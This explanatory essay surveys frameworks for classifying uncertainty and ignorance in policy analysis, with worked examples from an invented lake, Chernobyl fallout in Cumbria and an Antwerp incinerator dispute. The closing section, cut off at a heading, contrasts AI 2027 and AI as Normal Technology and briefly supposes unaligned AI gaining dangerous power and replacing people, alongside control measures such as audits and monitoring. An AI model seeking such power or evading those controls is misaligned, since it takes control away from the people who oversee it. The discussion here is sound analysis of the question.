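Recognised ignorance is deeper still. The analyst knows neither how the parts of the system are related nor how they vary, and has little scientific basis even for scenarios. If a foreign mussel has just reached the lake and nobody has studied it in similar water, the analyst can record little more than that it may matter. Further research might remove some of this ignorance, and Walker and colleagues call the rest indeterminacy.

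### Whether the analyst can assign likelihoods

Statistical uncertainty differs from scenario uncertainty in that the analyst can assign likelihoods to the possibilities. With fifty years of records, an analyst could estimate the odds of a dry year at the lake, but not the odds that the farmers switch to cows. Walker and colleagues also describe the border as a change from a continuum of outcomes to a set of separate possibilities. That description is a less reliable guide than likelihood, because a die has six separate outcomes with known odds.

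The level is harder to determine when someone can assign a likelihood. An agricultural economist may put the chance of a switch to dairy at 30%. By the 2003 definition, that probably doesn't make the uncertainty statistical, since nobody understands the causes any better than before. But Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty Terminology*, allow subjective probabilities at the corresponding level of a later version, so the economist's 30% would count there. The level therefore depends partly on what the analyst accepts as a probability, and two analysts who know the same things about the farms could put the uncertainty in different columns.

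Walker and colleagues also warn that studies reporting only statistical uncertainty assume that the model's relationships are roughly right and that the data represent the situation to which the model will be applied. The fire department could make these assumptions because the pattern of alarms was stable, and Walker said the policy would have worked badly if the pattern had been changing from year to year. For the lake, a precise margin of error on the settling figure is of little use if the mud is releasing phosphorus.

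The level of uncertainty affects how to plan. Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart his course around the globe years in advance, while Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored western United States, knew there would be forks in the route but not where. Like Lewis and Clark, an analyst facing deep uncertainty can't plan every step in advance, and might recommend a robust plan, which works acceptably in many situations, or an adaptive one, which is easy to change.

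### Four sources of variability

The third dimension, nature, separates epistemic uncertainty from variability, as in the earlier example of the bent coin and the fair one. Walker and colleagues list four sources of variability. The first is the randomness of nature, such as the rain that falls on the lake. The second is human behaviour, including the gap between what people say and do, as when farmers promise to use less fertiliser but don't. The third is the unpredictability of whole societies, which might suddenly start drinking more milk. The fourth is technological surprise, meaning a breakthrough or an unexpected side effect.

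Technological surprise is hard to classify. If a new fertiliser turns out to harm fish, the chemical was always harmful and a test could have shown it, so the uncertainty looks epistemic. Walker and colleagues still think analysts should try to identify the part of an uncertainty that research could reduce, because politicians may need to know.

### Filling in the matrix

The matrix has a row for each location, three columns for level and two for nature. Filled in for the invented lake, it might look like this:

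| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognised ignorance | Epistemic | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | | Whether to include the river downstream | | River downstream | |
| Model structure | | Whether the mud releases phosphorus | Effect of the mussel | Mud; mussel | |
| Model technical | | | Unnoticed mistakes in the spreadsheet | Spreadsheet mistakes | |
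| Inputs: driving forces | Flow from year to year | Flow in a changed climate; wheat or cows | | Climate; farming in part | Yearly flow; farming in part |
| Inputs: system data | Error in the measured load | | | Measured load | |
| Parameters | Settling, if the equation is right | | | Settling | |
| Model outcome | Spread of phosphorus within each scenario | Differences between scenarios | Anything the mussel changes | All the entries above | All the entries above |

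The flow falls in two levels at once. Suppose the records show an average of 10 million cubic metres a year with a standard deviation of 2 million. That variation is statistical. But the climate may also become wetter or drier over the coming decades, and the analyst has no reliable odds for either. A reasonable approach is to keep the yearly variation the same and run the model with three different averages:

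| Climate | Average flow (million cubic metres) | Phosphorus, one standard deviation either way (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Drier | 7 | 53 to 67 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 45 to 56 |
| Wetter | 12 | 42 to 50 |

Statistical uncertainty determines the width of each range, and the choice between the three rows is scenario uncertainty. The analyst would have to invent odds for the climates to merge the rows into a single range with a probability. Walker and colleagues expected such overlaps and suggested numbering the entries so readers could follow one input through several boxes.

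A filled box doesn't show how much the uncertainty matters. The mussel is in the column for recognised ignorance, but it may turn out to have no effect on phosphorus, while an ordinary measurement error in the load could determine whether the policy works. Walker and colleagues therefore recommended combining the matrix with sensitivity analysis, which measures how far each input moves the result, and with pedigree scores. They also wanted reviewers to fill in the matrix again independently, since a team may not notice that its own model is incomplete. They described their paper as a theoretical exercise and left testing the matrix on a real case for later.

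### The modellers' view

The matrix describes uncertainty from the modellers' point of view. It was designed to leave out the policymakers' view, which includes doubt about how to value the outcomes. Critics soon objected that this choice may exclude some of the most important uncertainties.

Suppose everyone accepts that the fertiliser limit at the lake would lower the phosphorus from 50 to 30 and cost the farms £200,000 a year. The swimmers think a clear lake is worth that, and the farmers don't. Doubt about the figure of 30 fits in the bottom row of the matrix, but there is no cell for a pure value disagreement, such as whether reaching 30 is worth £200,000 a year. Two analysts on opposite sides of that question could therefore fill in identical matrices.

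Values enter the matrix indirectly, through context. Walker and colleagues recognised that stakeholders' values and interests influence where the boundary goes, and that people with different worldviews perceive the same situation differently. If the swimmers ask how to get rid of the algae and the farmers ask how to keep the farms in business, the analyst can record that the framing is uncertain, but only as one analyst's doubt about which question to model. The matrix has no place to record who holds which framing, or why. The *Uncertainty Matrix* from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, covers values slightly more directly, with extra columns for the strength of the knowledge base and the value-ladenness of the analyst's choices.

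### Numbered levels

The 2003 paper was meant to give analysts a common vocabulary, but other researchers soon produced variants of its matrix, either to correct what they saw as shortcomings or to suit their own fields. In *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis*, Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010) reviewed these variants and tried to combine them. They kept the three dimensions, reworked the locations and levels, and added ambiguity as a third nature.

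A later revision of the Walker matrix added a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for possibilities that an analyst can rank by likelihood but not quantify. For example, an analyst may think a wetter climate more likely than an unchanged one, and an unchanged one more likely than a drier one, without being able to say by how much. The 2003 scheme counts this as scenario uncertainty, as if the analyst had no idea which was most likely.

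Ranking scenarios by likelihood can narrow an estimate considerably, even without probabilities. With the average flow in each climate, the lake model gives about 45 micrograms per litre for the wetter climate, 50 for the unchanged one and 59 for the drier one. If nothing is known about how likely each climate is, the expected concentration could be anywhere from 45 to 59. If the three climates cover every possibility and the analyst is right to rank the drier one as least likely, its probability can't be above one third. The expected concentration is then highest when all three are equally likely, at (45 + 50 + 59) / 3, or about 51. The ranking therefore cuts the width of the range by more than half.

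Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues set out five levels adapted from the 2010 revision. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, uses nearly the same five. Walker's 2011 lecture has four because it leaves out the level for ranking.

| What the analyst can do | 2003 matrix | Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit some uncertainty without measuring it | No separate level | Level 1 | Level 1 |
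| Give probabilities | Statistical uncertainty | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Rank the possibilities | No separate level | Level 3 | No separate level |
| List the possibilities but not rank them | Scenario uncertainty | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Admit that something unlisted may happen | Recognised ignorance | Level 5 | Level 4 |

Level 1 covers cases such as short-term planning, where the analyst changes a parameter slightly, sees that the result hardly changes, and carries on. It gives everyday practice a place on the scale, but Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel define it oddly, as applying to anyone who is unwilling or unable to measure the uncertainty. Someone who refuses to measure an uncertainty may be facing a small one or an enormous one.

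Numbering the levels has also brought back the inconsistent terminology that the 2003 paper was meant to fix. "Level 4" can mean that the analyst has a list of possible futures, or knows only that the future is unknown. Oehmen and Kwakkel, in a handbook chapter on engineering systems, reduce the scale to three levels called risk, uncertainty and ignorance. *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* lists other labels that researchers have used for degrees of uncertainty, including "well-defined", "local", "weak", "Knightian" and "severe". A reader who meets any of these terms needs to find out what the writer could do with the possible futures, for example whether the writer could list them.

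### Deep uncertainty and stakeholders' weights

"Deep uncertainty" has become the name of a field, and *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) surveys its tools. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues use the term for possibilities that an analyst can list but not rank. Walker quotes a wider definition from his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes.

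This definition covers the valuing of outcomes, which the 2003 paper had assigned to the policymakers' view and excluded. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel therefore define each level by what the analyst knows about the future world, the model, the outcomes and the weights, meaning the importance each stakeholder gives to each outcome. Walker's lecture wrongly lists the weights among the 2003 paper's locations.

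Adding weights lets the lake analyst run the comparison once with the swimmers' weights and once with the farmers', and show the council that its choice depends on which set it uses. If the fertiliser limit came out ahead under both sets, the council could adopt it without settling whose values should count.

It also blurs the line between uncertainty and disagreement. The swimmers and the farmers all know what they want. Yet Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use Level 4 both when people lack the knowledge to rank the possibilities and when decision makers cannot agree on a ranking. A council whose members all admit they have no idea what will happen to the lake would get the same rating as a council split between two confident factions, even though the first might benefit from research and the second might need a negotiator.

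### Ambiguity as a third nature

The 2003 paper mentioned ambiguity but did not treat it as a separate nature of uncertainty. Under context, it said that an ambiguous problem statement can lead analysts to answer the wrong question. It also listed ambiguities among the causes of imperfect knowledge, which made them epistemic and therefore something research might reduce. Other researchers objected that people can hold different, equally valid views of what a problem is, and that more facts may not reconcile them. *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* traces how these researchers came to treat ambiguity as a separate kind of uncertainty, and how the 2010 revision then adopted it alongside epistemic uncertainty and variability.

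The change gave rival framings a suitable column. The matrix had included a suitable row since 2003, the context location, to which Dewulf (2012) relates ambiguity in *Uncertainty of a third kind*. But the level columns still fit badly. Dewulf gives each nature its own scale. Lack of knowledge runs from perfect knowledge to total ignorance, unpredictability from complete determinism to complete chaos, and ambiguity from "unanimous clarity to total confusion". Two groups can each understand a lake very well and still see different problems in it, so measuring how little they know would not show how far their framings differ.

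In *Uncertainty management during conceptual modelling*, Macadam applies a variant of the Walker matrix in which one of the natures is "contradiction". Farmers in south-east Cambodia were sinking wells to irrigate their fields, raising concern that the water table might fall below the reach of household pumps. Published work seemed to disagree about whether groundwater irrigation was a threat to rural livelihoods or an opportunity, so Macadam recorded a contradiction about how the system behaved, at the scenario level. Macadam classed a separate uncertainty, about which developments would affect groundwater in future, as limited knowledge.

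Macadam then interviewed eight resource managers and agricultural practitioners who worked at national level, and mapped the causes and effects each one described. The sample was small and did not include the farmers themselves, but the maps changed both entries. The eight largely agreed about how the system worked. They thought growing only rice would use too much water and growing a wider range of crops would use less. They disagreed about what would shape farming in the years ahead. Some expected donor-run market programmes to shape it, and others expected government regulation to. The contradiction belonged with the driving forces, where Macadam had recorded only a lack of knowledge.

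The scheme was useful because filling it in prompted Macadam to arrange the interviews. But the first classification put the disagreement in the wrong place, and Macadam could correct it only by asking people what they thought the causes and effects were. The interviewees' agreement also gave the modellers something new to check, because nobody had tested whether a wider range of crops would need less water.

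## Ignorance and indeterminacy

A Walker matrix records an analyst's doubts about a model. Researchers in psychology, sociology and science studies have been more interested in who doesn't know something, who notices the gap, and whether anyone wants to fill it. In *A Vocabulary of Ignorance*, Smithson (1989) complained that the human sciences had mostly treated ignorance as secondary to knowledge. He proposed a tree-shaped taxonomy of ignorance.

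### Smithson's tree

*Ignorance* (Smithson, 2022) restated the definition behind the tree. Person A is ignorant from person B's viewpoint if A doesn't accept, or seems unaware of, ideas that B considers valid or possibly valid. The definition covers false beliefs as well as missing knowledge. A and B can also be the same person, as when someone realises they have forgotten a friend's birthday.

By this definition, ignorance is a relation between people. If one engineer thinks a sea wall must be four metres high and another is sure that three will do, each is ignorant from the other's viewpoint, and the definition favours neither. A minister listening to both is instead uncertain because their advice conflicts. Smithson later added this kind of uncertainty to his taxonomy as "conflictive uncertainty". He and other researchers found that people often consider it worse than other kinds of unknown,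 especially when experts disagree.

The tree first divides into error and irrelevance. Error is a state someone is in, such as lacking a fact or believing a false one. Irrelevance is something people do: they ignore what they don't need or want to know, or what they think they shouldn't know. With examples from the invented lake, the tree looks like this:

| Branch | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
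| Error: distortion | Confusion | An inspector reads the nitrogen column as phosphorus |
| | Inaccuracy | The analyst thinks the load is 800 kilograms when it is 1,000 |
| Error: incompleteness | Absence | Nobody has the records for one year |
| | Uncertainty: probability | Next summer will probably be dry |
| | Uncertainty: vagueness | A farmer says he spreads 30 to 40 bags of fertiliser |
| | Uncertainty: ambiguity | A report calls the water "clear", which could mean transparent or unpolluted |
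| Irrelevance | Untopicality | Nobody cares how deep the lake was in Roman times |
| | Taboo | The farms' accounts are confidential |
| | Undecidability | "This sentence is false" |

Undecidability is an odd member of its branch because nobody has to ignore the paradox in the last row, which logicians have studied for centuries.

A modeller's scheme has no category for irrelevance, partly because every model leaves out almost everything in the world, so a list of what the analyst ignored would never end. An analyst can record a doubt about the model's boundary in the context row of the Walker matrix, but one who thinks the farms' accounts are irrelevant has no such doubt to record. To record a taboo, the analyst would also have to record who forbade the question, and the matrix has no column for people.

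For studying disputes, though, irrelevance may be the more useful half of the tree. Suppose a hydrologist considers the farms' finances irrelevant, while an economist thinks they determine whether farmers will obey the fertiliser limit. The hydrologist's matrix would omit the finances, so the disagreement would appear only if someone compared that matrix with the economist's.

### Wynne's four kinds

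Brian Wynne, a professor of science studies, was concerned with how governments use science. His *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) distinguished risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy.

With risk, people know the possible effects and their probabilities, and can multiply the size of each effect by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 million is an expected loss of £1,000. With uncertainty, they may know the possible effects but not the probabilities. With ignorance, they don't know some of the important effects, so they don't know which questions to ask. Wynne's example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in fridges and spray cans. The people who assessed and approved them in the 1960s did not know that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere or how they would react there, so they overlooked the damage to the ozone layer.

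An outcome is indeterminate when it depends on conditions or conduct that nobody has settled yet, so more research can't determine it. For example, an estimate of the harm from a pesticide may assume that farmers wear gloves and follow the label. Toxicologists can make the estimate more precise, but their work won't determine what the farmers do. Wynne restated his scheme in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019), where he also used "indeterminacy" for the habit of forgetting the conditions under which scientists established a piece of knowledge and then applying it too widely.

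The pesticide example shows why Wynne calls the four kinds "incommensurate dimensions", with no common measure, rather than steps on one scale. One question can involve all four, and reducing one may leave the others unchanged. He complains that regulators nonetheless treat them all as risk. When regulators do admit to uncertainty, he says, they assume that more research of the same kind will soon put them in control.

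Ignorance is particularly hard to include in an official assessment. At a public meeting in London in 2001, a British government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on releases of genetically modified (GM) organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns" in GM plants. The chair replied, "Which unknowns?" The commission suggested warning ministers that such unknowns might exist, but the chair refused, saying that scientists have to be specific. The chair was right that nobody can assess an effect that nobody has thought of, but a general warning needn't name the effect. A low pedigree score is a warning of that kind. The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* is to acknowledge ignorance as well as uncertainty and risk.

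### Cumbrian sheep farms after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and several other areas, with assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, it extended the ban indefinitely. The restricted area in Cumbria shrank from about 500 farms to 150 within three months, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne published his interviews with the farmers in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* in 1992.

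The three-week forecast came from a model of alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plants can't take it up, and a lamb that has eaten contaminated grass gets no second dose. If a lamb lost half its caesium every ten days, to use an invented figure, it would have a quarter left after 20 days on clean grass. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up again, the sheep ate the new growth, and the contamination stayed high. Scientists had studied peaty soil only for physical processes such as erosion, not for the chemical mobility of caesium. The mistake became apparent only over the next two years.

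The scientists also knew little about hill farming. They advised farmers to wait before selling, and some who waited missed the sale deadline and lost their compensation. They recommended keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". To test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would help, they fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

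Several kinds of uncertainty occurred together. One was ordinary measurement error. A farmer saw 13 or 14 sheep fail a radiation test, but only three failed when the tester repeated it, because sheep "jump about a bit". Another was ignorance about peat. When a lamb would be fit for sale also depended partly on where the farmer could graze it, so even a perfect model of the soil would not have predicted the date.

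Wynne's scheme describes how people produce and use knowledge. When two experts disagree, it directs attention to the conditions each takes for granted. A soil chemist and a farmer might give different dates for the end of the ban because the chemist assumes lambs can stay in the valley. This is useful, but it can make a dispute seem more about institutions than it is. The forecast, for example, failed mainly because the model was for the wrong soil. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government at the time.

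### Maintaining ignorance

People can also produce or maintain ignorance by withholding a finding or never making a measurement. Some historians call the study of this agnotology. Cumbria is a documented case. The contaminated hills are close to the Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly Windscale, where a reactor caught fire in 1957 and released radioactive iodine and caesium over much the same area as the later Chernobyl fallout. Nearby farmers had to pour away their milk for several weeks, but the authorities kept much about the fire secret, and the fuller extent of the cover-up emerged only after 1987. In 1990 a television programme revealed that the reactor had been leaking radioactive material before the fire, because spent fuel lay in the airflow up its chimney, and the authorities could have blamed any contamination on the fire.

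After Chernobyl, many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield. Government scientists answered that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises as the material ages because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield.

The scientists presented this ratio as a fingerprint, but a mixture has a ratio somewhere between the two. If a sample contained 50 units of caesium-137 from each source, it would contain 25 + 5 = 30 units of caesium-134, a ratio of about 3.3 to one. It later emerged that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

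The farmers asked the agriculture ministry for hilltop measurements from before 1986, which would have helped. The ministry referred them first to a document that contained only post-Chernobyl data, and then to earlier data from the lowland coast. The farmers concluded that the ministry was either hiding hilltop measurements or had never taken any. One farmer thought the health department deliberately avoided testing people for radioactivity so that nobody who blamed Sellafield for an illness would have evidence. The secrecy about the fire is well documented, but the motive for the missing measurements isn't. Wynne calls the question of what research the authorities had done "extremely complex".

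A Walker matrix would correctly classify the missing measurements as epistemic uncertainty in the system data, but it would not show that the authorities might have had a reason to leave the gap. Smithson's "taboo" comes closer to capturing that. The farmers and the scientists had a data disagreement about where the caesium came from, but many farmers distrusted the scientists' data because of how officials had treated them since 1957, so another survey by the same ministry might not have persuaded them.

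### Whether ignorance lies on a scale

Walker and colleagues, by contrast, treat indeterminacy as the irreducible part of ignorance and place it near the far end of their scale of uncertainty levels. They assume one can rank uncertainties by how far they fall short of complete knowledge. On that view, a government deciding whether to ban a chemical should consider how little anyone knows when setting how much proof of harm to require.

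Wynne assumes instead that knowledge holds only under certain conditions. Even a thoroughly studied chemical may have effects that depend on how people use it, so indeterminacy can arise at any level. He concludes that precaution should be normal wherever harm is possible.

Three of Wynne's kinds (risk, uncertainty and ignorance) form a rough scale. Someone facing a risk has a list of possible effects and a probability for each. Someone facing uncertainty lacks the probabilities, and someone facing ignorance also lacks part of the list. Indeterminacy doesn't fit on this scale, because a person may have the whole list and good probabilities, but these hold only if other people follow the instructions.

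Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, found a different fault in the scale. If uncertainty is a state of confidence, people can be certain and wrong, and unrecognised ignorance is not low confidence. An entry in the level column therefore records what analysts think they know. The scientists who promised a three-week ban would have put their forecast near the determinism end. Their ignorance about peat belonged at the opposite end, but they could not have put it there without recognising it.

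Smithson describes how the sociologist Matthias Gross avoided this problem by keeping unrecognised ignorance, which he called nescience, out of his "house of the unknown". The house contains nonknowledge, which is specific enough that someone could in principle remove it, and negative knowledge, which is knowing that one can't find something out. The behaviour of caesium in peat was nescience for the scientists who made the forecast. It became nonknowledge once the contamination failed to fall and they began to look for the reason.

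The choice between the two views matters most when a risk seems well measured. An analyst who thinks of indeterminacy as the far end of a scale may assume that a risk with a good probability estimate has no indeterminacy. Walker and colleagues would not encourage this, since they warn that statistics can mislead when the model is wrong. But an analyst who follows Wynne must always ask what conditions the probability depends on. In Cumbria, scientists who asked this might have examined the peat and consulted the farmers.

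If every technology involves ignorance and indeterminacy, as Wynne argues, saying so doesn't help a government decide whether to worry more about a new bridge or a new pesticide. Wynne partly answers this objection by saying that although nobody can define degrees of ignorance precisely, some conditions make it likely to be greater, such as a rush to make money from immature research. He suggests going more slowly, keeping alternatives available in case one technology turns out to be harmful, and asking who benefits before accepting the chance of surprises. A government that took this advice would still need to rank technologies roughly by how much ignorance to expect, even if ignorance and indeterminacy have no common scale.

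### Stirling's two-by-two table

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, used two axes where Walker and colleagues used one scale. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, separated people's confidence about probabilities from their confidence about possibilities, meaning what the outcomes are and how to define them. This gives four cells, here with an example in each:

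| | Confident about possibilities | Not confident about possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about probabilities** | Risk: how many calls from a Bronx alarm box will be for building fires | Ambiguity: whether a GM crop that is safe to eat but drives out small farms does harm |
| **Not confident about probabilities** | Uncertainty: whether the farmers around the lake will switch to dairy | Ignorance: what CFCs would do to the atmosphere, as of the 1960s |

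Ambiguity, unlike uncertainty, can continue after the event. People may agree about what a GM crop did to yields, wildlife and rural incomes and still disagree about whether it did harm. This sense of ambiguity is broader than Smithson's, which can be as simple as a word with two meanings.

Stirling warns that the cells describe people's subjective views of what they know, not objectively better or worse states of knowledge, so two experts may put the same question in different cells. If a regulator treats a GM crop as a matter of risk and a critic treats it as a matter of ambiguity, a better estimate of the chance of an allergic reaction probably won't resolve their disagreement. The table is less helpful when experts choose the same cell but still disagree. For example, two experts may agree that nobody knows the odds of a switch to dairy, yet disagree about whether the council should prepare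 for one.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, deny that the uncertainty cell is needed. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* reports that they consider subjective probability the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes, and in principle an adequate way to represent both gaps in knowledge and variability. Other probability theorists reply that there may be no firm basis for confidence in any particular distribution.

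Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but denies that these yield a single objective figure. Suppose one agronomist puts the chance of a switch to dairy at 10% and another puts it at 70%. Each can plan coherently using their own figure, but a council that saw only the average, 40%, would have a number neither agronomist believes and wouldn't know that they disagreed. So the Bayesians may be right that each agronomist can use a probability, and Stirling may still be right that the council can't get a single objective one from them. Neither argument removes ambiguity, because people have to agree on what counts as harm before they can agree on how likely it is.

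## Ambiguity between rival problem framings

Ambiguity arises when people frame the same problem in different but valid ways. A frame is someone's view of what the problem is, and it guides which facts they look for and which solutions they consider. For example, two people may know a water system equally well, but one who sees water as an economic good will tend to think about prices and markets, while one who sees it as a human right will think about laws that guarantee a supply.

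### Knowing too little and knowing differently

In *Toward a Relational Concept of Uncertainty*, a 2008 paper on managing water and other natural resources, Brugnach, Dewulf and colleagues call a situation uncertain when there is no unique and complete understanding of the system being managed. Understanding may be incomplete because people know too little, and it may not be unique because people understand the system in different ways.

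They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty (unpredictability, incomplete knowledge and multiple knowledge frames, which is their term for ambiguity) and apply each to a natural, a technical and a social system. For an invented town that often floods, the nine combinations might be:

| | Natural system | Technical system | Social system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unpredictability** | How much rain will fall next winter | When a pump will break down | How residents will react to a warning |
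| **Incomplete knowledge** | How much water the soil upstream can hold | How strong the old dyke is | How many households are insured |
| **Multiple frames** | Whether floods are a threat or part of a healthy river | Whether the dyke protects the town or floods its neighbour | Whether the trouble is late warnings or houses in the wrong place |

Brugnach and colleagues call their concept relational because they think uncertainty depends on a person's relation to the problem and to the other people involved. An engineer working alone on the dyke may face no ambiguity. If someone from the neighbouring village joins the work and asks why the water always ends up there, the problem becomes ambiguous, although neither of them knows any less. The Walker matrix records one analyst's doubts, so an analyst using it could easily miss ambiguity that arises between people, even with ambiguity added as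 a third nature of uncertainty.

### Four things that look like ambiguity

A word or phrase is vague when it lacks sharp boundaries. If two councillors agree that 10,000 cars a day is "too much traffic" but argue about 8,000, they can end the argument by picking a number. Their disagreement is harder to recognise when the phrase is ambiguous, with one councillor worried about queues and the other about children crossing the road. Agreeing on a limit of 8,000 would not resolve the ambiguity, because the second councillor would still be unhappy if traffic fell to the limit but the remaining cars went faster.

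Economists use "ambiguity" differently, to mean unknown probabilities. In their standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn. This kind of ambiguity, which is labeled uncertainty in Stirling's table, can arise for one person facing a single, well-understood bet. An old dam may involve both kinds. If engineers establish that its previously unknown chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year, they remove the economist's kind. But if the engineers want to know how to strengthen the dam and the local anglers want to know why the river has a dam at all, knowing the figure won't bring them closer to agreement.

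A definitional disagreement should disappear when people stop using the disputed word. Suppose two doctors argue about whether obesity is a disease. If they set the word aside and agree about the causes, the harms and what to do, they were only arguing about a word. But one may still ask which patients need treatment while the other asks why unhealthy food is so cheap. In that case, they were also arguing partly about who should deal with obesity.

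Framing disagreements are hardest to distinguish from value disagreements, because people often choose a frame that reflects what they care about. Suppose a water official proposes higher prices to reduce waste and has never asked how many poor households would lose their supply. A colleague shows her that 2,000 would. If she drops the plan, she already cared about those households, but her frame had left them out. If she accepts the figure and still prefers the plan, she and her colleague probably disagree about values.

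### The Antwerp incinerator workshop

Neerland is a neighbourhood in Wilrijk, on the edge of Antwerp in Belgium. In the 1990s it lay between two municipal waste incinerators, about 800 and 1,200 metres away. After a cluster of birth defects came to light there, researchers investigated whether the residents were in danger.

One team looked for chromosome damage in the blood cells of 24 local children and 20 children from another neighbourhood. They found no difference, though they thought parents' smoking might have hidden one. A team working with routine health data could neither confirm nor rule out an excess of birth defects. Among the Neerland children, longer exposure of the mother went with lower odds of a defect (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.95). Incinerator smoke is unlikely to protect unborn children, so this result more likely reflects other differences between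 families. The team saw no sign of a major health threat.

Craye, Funtowicz and Van der Sluijs (2005) used the controversy to develop a way of discussing uncertainty, described in *A Reflexive Approach to Dealing with Uncertainties in Environmental Health Risk Science*. The discussion is based on the pedigree of knowledge and is meant to help people explore uncertainties in relation to different scientific framings, social perspectives and policy options. Participants in an Antwerp workshop examined three studies using a pedigree matrix, which had a column for problem framing alongside columns for more familiar aspects of quality.

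The epidemiological study scored (1–2, 1–2, 2, 2–3, 0). Taking the midpoint of each range gives a mean of (1.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 0) / 5, or 1.5, which looks mediocre but not alarming, even though the zero means the study failed completely on one criterion.

Problem framing understandably took up most of the workshop's time. Scientists can rate a method by comparing it with accepted practice, but they have no accepted practice for choosing which question to ask. An epidemiologist may ask whether birth defects are more common near the chimneys than elsewhere. A parent may ask whether it is safe to stay, and the council may ask whether to close an incinerator. A study that can't confirm or exclude an excess of birth defects may be a respectable attempt at the epidemiologist's question but useless to the parent.

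People can give a study's framing the same score and still disagree about it. A doctor might give it a 1 because it lumps together defects with different causes, and a resident might give it a 1 because it ignores asthma. Both would want to replace the study's question, but with different ones.

The workshop's method also remained centred on science. The organisers began with three scientific studies and asked people to judge them, so a resident could object that a study addressed the wrong question but had no study of the right one to score. Someone who complained that the city had put one neighbourhood between two incinerators would have had little to rate. The organisers could have dealt with this by asking everyone what they wanted to know before looking for studies that might help.

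### Whether more data can settle a framing difference

The case that more data cannot settle a framing difference has four steps:

1. A person's frame determines which question they want answered.
2. Any study answers some particular question.
3. Someone with a different question can therefore accept all the findings and have no reason to change their mind.
4. There is no neutral question from which everyone has to start, so no study can show whose question is the right one.

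The first three steps fit Neerland fairly well. A resident can accept every result on chromosomes and birth defects and still object to having two incinerators nearby. The fourth step is weaker because a frame usually depends on factual claims as well as a choice of question, and research can show that those claims are false.

For much of the twentieth century, for example, many doctors saw stomach ulcers as a problem of stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified a bacterium that turned out to cause most ulcers, and doctors began to prescribe antibiotics. Most doctors lost interest in the role of stress, though nobody had proved that it was wrong to ask about it. The question had seemed important largely because people believed stress was the main cause, and doctors no longer believed that.

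*Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects* (2018) also challenges the idea that data and frames are separate. It criticises treating each uncertainty in a project in isolation, and explores how "not knowing enough" relates to "knowing differently". In a hypothetical case where nobody knows whether a bank of sand will survive a storm, an ecologist can frame it as a new habitat, while an engineer can frame relying on it as a risk to people's homes. A few winters of measurements might bring their frames closer together, or at least make one of them harder to defend.

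Data can discredit a frame, but they can't be used to choose between frames whose factual claims are all true. Before paying for research, it would help to ask the people on each side which of their beliefs would have to be false for them to lose interest in their own question.

### AI as normal technology against superintelligence

In 2025, two widely read accounts of the future of AI appeared two weeks apart. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to dkalish's summary in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people end up living alongside such systems if they manage to align them with human values, and AI replaces them if they don't.

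The other was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its economic effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it.

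Narayanan and Kapoor agree with people who hold the superintelligence view that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say that people with that view doubt anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on limiting the systems' power, with measures such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

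*AI as Normal Technology* argues that the differences between the camps "are unlikely to be empirically resolved". Its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values. This sounds like ambiguity, but some parts of the bundle are ordinary forecasts.

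#### The forecasts

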